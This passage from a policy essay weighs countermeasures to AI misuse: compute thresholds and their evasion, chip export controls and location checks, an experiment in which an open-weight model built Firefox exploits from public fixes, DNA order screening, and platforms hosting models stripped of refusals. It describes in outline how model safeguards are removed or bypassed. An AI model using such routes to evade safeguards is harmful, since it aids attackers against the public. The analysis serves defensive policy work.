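| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | Just under 7 months |

Ho considers the evidence shoddy. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the estimates rest on few models. The error bars on those estimates together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some gains may also appear only in large training runs. In one study that Ho discusses, replacing an older design with the transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If larger models follow this pattern, a developer confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest, and the threshold would last longer.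 Better training data also explains much of the progress, and it is unclear how far those gains depend on scale.

Total training compute doesn't reliably predict a model's ability, even within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI made a stronger model with less compute by putting more effort into the later stages of training.

Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that rate, a copy of a 10^26-operation model would need 3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Part of the saving arises because people usually don't count the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator could include it, but would need to know which model's answers the developer had used. Distillation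 on its own helps a follower approach the leader's ability but not surpass it.

### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also train a weaker model and have it use more computing on each question, by reasoning at greater length or trying many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covers this. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model did more computing when used. Ansari reports no experiment that achieved this hundredfold reduction, which would presumably vary by task. Trying many answers works well when a computer can check them, as in much of hacking, and badly when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

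The developer saves compute in training but uses more each time someone runs the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker model needs an extra 10^20 operations per task. After 990,000 tasks, the extra operations would equal the 99 × 10^24 saved in training. A gang with a few dozen targets would use far less compute overall, but a company serving millions of customers would soon need more chips than if it had trained the larger model.

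Developers can hide a large training run by spreading it over many small clusters. This doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the law still applies, but the authorities may never notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that owners register any cluster above a certain speed or memory size, and that governments support this with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

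### Limits based on results

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a different measure: perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and major new abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on scores they will not go below until they can monitor their models better.

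A more efficient training method would not help a developer stay under such a limit, because the score depends on the result, not the compute spent. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently, and that the score covers only pretraining. For example, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the base model's score would not have reflected any of the improvement in hacking.

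### Export controls in late 2026

Chip controls apply regardless of the methods a developer uses. The United States introduced broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and relaxed them. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200, a strong but no longer leading chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports, citing congressional data, that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Not all of these chips have necessarily been delivered, but the number approved is many times what one leading training run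 needs.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced chips if it will rent more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, at one site or across linked ones. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule removed a never-enforced control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

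The limit restricts large training runs much more than it restricts the use of existing models. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. But they could reach 10^24, the figure in Ansari's illustration, in under six weeks, and they could run dozens of copies of a large open-weight model from the first day.

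### Chips that report their location

Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips a data centre has and where they are. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The pending Chip Security Act, as introduced, let manufacturers choose the tracking method.

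Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip has been moved, though, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay.

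Location checks make smuggling harder but don't reveal who is using a chip remotely or for what purpose. Some researchers therefore propose hardware that can verify the type of work or block a forbidden training run, which is much more difficult. Barnett wants monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing a company's secrets, but expects that states may come to distrust it because a rival could find a way around it. The last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end lawful use of the chips. Ansari examined 20 measures for the related problem of controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

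### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

Smugglers typically buy chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. An expert told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of chips reached China this way in three months of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is 25,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster if one buyer had received them all. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case. In November, the government blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which the authorities had investigated for more than two years.

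Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them because it was legal. The US government announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, declined to enforce it, and replaced it only in November 2026. HeadTopics reports that in the meantime data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, and that Chinese companies could rent them to train and run models. The new rule should reduce this, but a developer can still try to hide who owns it or split its work among unconnected providers.

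Chinese-made chips need no American export licence, but every maker of advanced chips depends on a very concentrated supply chain. Barnett names two of its bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print the finest circuits. The November rule adds restrictions on foreign factories that make advanced chips for unapproved designers. Barnett thinks governments can track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

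DeepSeek has given one of the clearest accounts of which chips a Chinese developer used. Its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, describes about 2.8 million chip-hours of training on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first American controls. The same training would take about five months on 750 of these chips. The model's size and the amount of training text imply roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to DeepSeek. Z.AI said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a picture generator, entirely on Huawei chips.

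This evidence concerns older or smaller models. It does not show which chips trained GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so it also does not show whether the controls slowed their development or American licences helped it.

### What a shortage of chips can still do

Chip controls can be useful even if some chips get through. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so a developer that loses one source can't simply buy elsewhere. The chips for very large training runs would be hardest to replace. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10^27 operations needs 200,000 chips or more. A smuggler would struggle to assemble and power that many unnoticed.

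The formula for thresholds also gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a shortage leaves a developer with a fraction f of the compute it would otherwise have, more efficient training makes up the loss after ln(1/f)/ln(r) years. Halving a developer's compute would delay it by 3.6 months at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, 7.6 months at threefold and about two months at fiftyfold. AISI and CAISI estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by around four months in hacking, so a further delay of 3.6 months would almost double the time defenders have to prepare.

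The real delay could be longer, because developers also need chips to discover better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises research finding that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. The delay could also be shorter if a developer distils a rival's model, copies published methods or improves a model it already has, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

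A chip shortage also limits how widely people can use a finished model. If one copy runs on eight chips, 750 chips can run 93 copies. That restricts a hosting company with millions of users, or a criminal who wants thousands of AI agents attacking at once. It doesn't stop a small group planning a biological attack, which may need only one copy for a few weeks.

Export controls are also a blunt safety measure because they restrict developers by country. They slow a careful Chinese developer as much as a careless one, and they don't prevent an American company from publishing a dangerous model. H200 licences already depend partly on the customer's security procedures, and the government could also require developers to run safety tests before releasing the weights of any model trained on the chips. Developers with enough smuggled or Chinese chips could ignore this condition, but others would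 risk losing their licensed supply.

### How to tell whether the delay is worth its cost

The benefit depends on how many months of delay the controls add and how much harm each month prevents. In the invented example of switching, a good substitute let misusers do 300 more units of harm a year, or 25 a month, so a delay of 3.6 months would prevent 90 units. Governments would have to weigh this against lost sales, the cost of inspections, and the damage to honest businesses. Holland & Knight warns, for instance, that chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Controls may also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, which would weaken later controls.

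The policy changes of 2026 make it possible to estimate the delay. Once the 90-day period ends in February 2027, Chinese developers that relied on rented computing abroad should fall further behind than those that own their chips. Developers that received H200s earlier in 2026 should have caught up faster than those that didn't. Researchers would need to know each developer's chips and training compute, which companies could disclose to a neutral auditor if they won't publish them. If the lag hardly differs between developers with better and worse access to chips, compute is probably not what holds them back.

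A longer lag would help little if defenders didn't use it, so researchers should also record how many serious software flaws organisations fix in the added months, and whether vaccine and DNA-screening programmes reach milestones they would otherwise have missed. To see whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry in the long term, researchers could compare the output of Chinese chip factories with forecasts made before each new control. If the controls gave defenders four extra months for repairs but made that industry mature years earlier, the delay lost later would be longer than the one gained now.

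## Whether protection outside the AI system avoids the problem

The extra months that chip controls might provide are useful only if people use them for defence, for example by repairing software or making dangerous materials harder to obtain. Unlike safeguards on a single model, a software repair still works when an attacker switches to another AI system. But attackers can find substitutes for these targets too, such as a computer that hasn't been updated or a supplier that doesn't screen its customers.

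### Finding software flaws before attackers do

The defenders in Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations at first, used Mythos Preview to search their own code. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

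Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired. It gave fuller figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged about 6,200 flaws there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75.

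Repairs were slow because people had to verify each flaw, write the fix and test it. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. An organisation's ability to make repairs may therefore matter more than having the best model.

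The security company VulnCheck criticised the project's later results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that Anthropic's public record of the open-source work listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, and that only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. That is 0.6%, but most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had received 4,866 findings that were still unfixed, so they had fixed about 4% of those they knew about. The record may omit some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

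Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but minor ones. The other nine still needed assessment. False reports leave maintainers less time for real ones.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders had repaired the important flaws in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the total number of flaws its partners have repaired, which would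 be the best single measure of the project's success.

### The gap between a fix and an update

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the program's code before users receive it as an update. During this delay, known as the patch gap, attackers can study the fix while users are still running the flawed version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment that Lambert cited, which tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap.

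GLM-5.3 was tested against six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours per version and could use only information that was public when that version came out. It produced a working attack on all six, at about $1,000 of computing each, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacker's web page could read a visitor's files and could also have stolen saved passwords.

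Epoch AI wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Few amateurs could afford that, but a criminal group could, and it might then reuse the preparation for each new version. No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.AI's own, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

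Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. This may mean that Chrome is a harder target, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. A browser with several layers of protection gives defenders more than one chance to stop an attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions, for example, also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder.

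The main lesson is to deliver updates faster. Both browsers now ship them weekly. In a simplified case where developers publish fixes evenly through the week and deliver them all at the end, an attack that takes two days to build would be ready before delivery for 71% of the fixes, and one that takes 12 hours for 93%. With daily updates, the two-day attack would never be ready before delivery, and the 12-hour attack would be ready for half of the fixes. Users who put off installing an update would remain exposed for longer.

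Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can deliver them. This will help less as models get better at working out what a fix changed by examining only the finished program, which Anthropic has shown Mythos can do with Windows.

Projects like Glasswing can therefore increase the danger for a while, because the flaws they find lead to published fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue they can use against anyone who hasn't installed it. Power and water companies may take a long time to install them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find it especially difficult to repair their systems. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, but Ji considers it an open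 question how much this will help those with few resources. An attacker who can't get into an up-to-date browser may still get into a small clinic's old server, or trick an employee into revealing a password.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Many DNA suppliers already check orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

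*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes the comparison in terms of sets. Let β be the short pieces that make up controlled sequences, β′ the variants of those pieces that would probably still work, and α the pieces that also occur in harmless organisms and common laboratory materials. The software looks for pieces in the set

(β + β′) − α.

Including β′ makes it harder to evade the check with small changes. Subtracting α prevents false alarms, because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless ones.

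The case for screening has grown stronger as DNA synthesis has become cheaper. In 2002, when researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, the DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has risen from dozens to many thousands.

Screening software needs regular maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts a 2025 study in *Science* in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI evaded the software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous, and the companies released fixes before the study was published. But a supplier that never installs such a fix still has a known weakness in its screening.

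### What the American policy covers

The policy of 5 November 2026 makes screening, which had been voluntary, a condition of federal life-sciences funding, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their software, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to check their own laboratories.

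The policy also covers desktop machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has approved. Machines already in laboratories are a substitute for the new ones. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that people could misuse the older machines, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them but doesn't require it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but thinks a determined person could get around the 50-nucleotide limit.

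Privately funded work is a larger gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure probably understates the gap because it covers only research, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding.

Congress could close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for DNA suppliers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in 2027. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. Gammack also wants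 mandatory screening, because a supplier that skips the checks saves money and can win orders that a careful rival delays or refuses.

### Suppliers outside the rules

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known nucleic acid suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. *India’s DNA synthesis landscape* reports that companies selling within India have no duty to screen.

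DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders is as useful as DNA from one that does. In the simple model of switching, the substitute therefore has a quality of 1, and the share of protection lost equals s, the share of misusers who switch. If 30% of them switched to a supplier that doesn't screen, screening would keep 70% of its protection.

The value of s may be lower for DNA orders than for chatbots. A person refused by one chatbot can try another within a minute and at no risk. A DNA order costs money, takes time to arrive and requires a delivery address, and a flagged order may lead to a visit from the FBI. People who can't tell which suppliers screen take that risk with every order.

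Foreign suppliers may also start screening even if their own country does not require it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that American rules could spread because suppliers want access to the American market. This incentive is weak for a supplier that sells only at home. Mehta and Hopkins also describe parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

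Worldwide screening of DNA orders could still be bypassed because, as Gronvall points out, researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones.

### Platforms that distribute modified models

Most people find open-weight models through a few large sharing platforms, especially Hugging Face. A platform can remove a modified model, hide it from search results, or make users identify themselves before downloading it. These measures act outside the model, so retraining can't bypass them.

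WXXI News found thousands of abliterated models, whose refusals have been stripped out, on Hugging Face, so the platform evidently does not remove models for that alone. Stricter rules would also affect the security researchers and police trainers who use such models lawfully. A platform could spare them by judging models by purpose, for instance by removing those tuned to make sexual images of a particular person while keeping general models that don't refuse.

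Platforms could also enforce developers' licences. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) include distribution platforms among the groups responsible for safe release. They note that licence terms alone are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

If one platform bans a model, users can still get it from another download site or from another person. Anyone with a cheap laptop can also remove the safeguards from a small model themselves. A ban on one platform would therefore do little to stop someone determined to misuse a model, but it could still reduce casual use. The DDoS services that police seized lost most of their traffic even when they returned under new addresses. Removing a popular model from the best-known platform might have a similar effect, at least until users learned where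 else to look.

### Marking fakes and signing originals

AI companies can mark the pictures, recordings and text their models produce so that people can recognise them as artificial. The mark may be a label in the file or a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people normally can't. Tse and colleagues explain that a company that hosts its model can add marks on its own servers, but anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step. A developer can try to build the watermark into the weights, but users can retrain the model to remove it.

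A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 pictures come from AI and half of those carry a mark. Then 100 of the 900 unmarked pictures, or one in nine, would still be AI-generated. Most deliberate forgeries would probably be among those 100, since forgers have the strongest reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. Marks still help identify AI pictures that people share without meaning to deceive anyone.

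A digital signature instead identifies authentic material. A news agency, for example, can use a secret key to compute a signature from each photograph it publishes. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the file. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, however good the image generator is.

Signatures have their own weaknesses. A signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but it doesn't show that the picture is genuine, because a camera can sign a photograph of a fake. A website can also accidentally break the signature by shrinking the picture. Above all, most genuine material has no signature, so viewers can't treat every unsigned video of a protest as a forgery. A forger can exploit this by attributing a fake to an anonymous witness instead of a news agency. Signatures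 work best where the recipient knows to expect one, as with software updates or official announcements.

### Rules for choosing a measure

These cases imply that defenders should protect the target of an attack where possible. Mozilla can't control which model an attacker uses, but it can fix the flaw that any model would exploit. The fix fully protects only users who install it, so organisations should count up-to-date computers as well as flaws found.

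Verifying what is legitimate is also often easier than recognising everything harmful. A new desktop DNA machine that runs only authorised jobs doesn't have to detect dangerous ones itself, though the screener that authorises them does. The same principle can protect payments. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank that confirms large transfers by calling a number already on file could stop such a fraud without AI, whether the caller was a person or a cloned voice.

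Defenders should place protections at points that have few alternatives. One company delivers Firefox updates to about 200 million users, so improving its update schedule protects everyone who accepts the updates. There are more than 700 DNA suppliers, so if a rule binds only some of them, determined customers will go to the others. A point also has fewer alternatives in practice if searching for them is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

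The capability lag limits how long defenders have to use stronger models before attackers catch up. By convention, researchers keep a new software flaw secret for up to 90 days so that developers can repair it. If the lag is four months, a flaw that defenders find on the first day may become public with only a month left for users to install the fix, and one they find after five weeks may become public after the lag has ended. Developers can repair a flaw sooner, but only if someone is available to write the fix. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, Axios reported. Maintainers took about that long on average to repair one serious flaw.

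Finally, testers should try a measure against the best available substitute. Epoch AI did this when it attacked current Firefox versions with an open-weight model and found that weekly updates were too slow. NIST's planned tests of certified suppliers will show whether those suppliers' screening works, but not how easily a refused customer could buy elsewhere. To measure that, an authorised team could also order a harmless stand-in sequence from uncertified suppliers. Similarly, a platform could remove a modified model, ask volunteers to find an equivalent, and record how many succeed and how long they take.

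### Costs, delays and harms without a checkpoint

These measures often leave work to people who did not create the risk. Volunteer maintainers have to sort through thousands of AI-generated reports. Esvelt expects the DNA policy to add greatly to the work of biosafety officers, and Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get enough money to carry out its part in time. If nobody pays for this work, a measure required by law may provide little protection.

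These protections also take longer to adopt than a new model takes to release. The American DNA policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it, and it will not take full effect for almost another year. Open-weight models improved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months. Defenders therefore have to begin before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, when they are still unsure whether the expense is necessary.

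Some harms cannot be intercepted outside the AI system. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so a signature on genuine photographs would not help. Restricting laboratory supplies or fixing flaws in other software would not stop a chatbot from encouraging someone to commit suicide. In such cases, safeguards on the models people already use, and platforms that make the worst modified copies hard to find, may prevent more harm than any measure further from the AI system. Many of the people involved act on impulse or in distress, and even a small obstacle may stop them.
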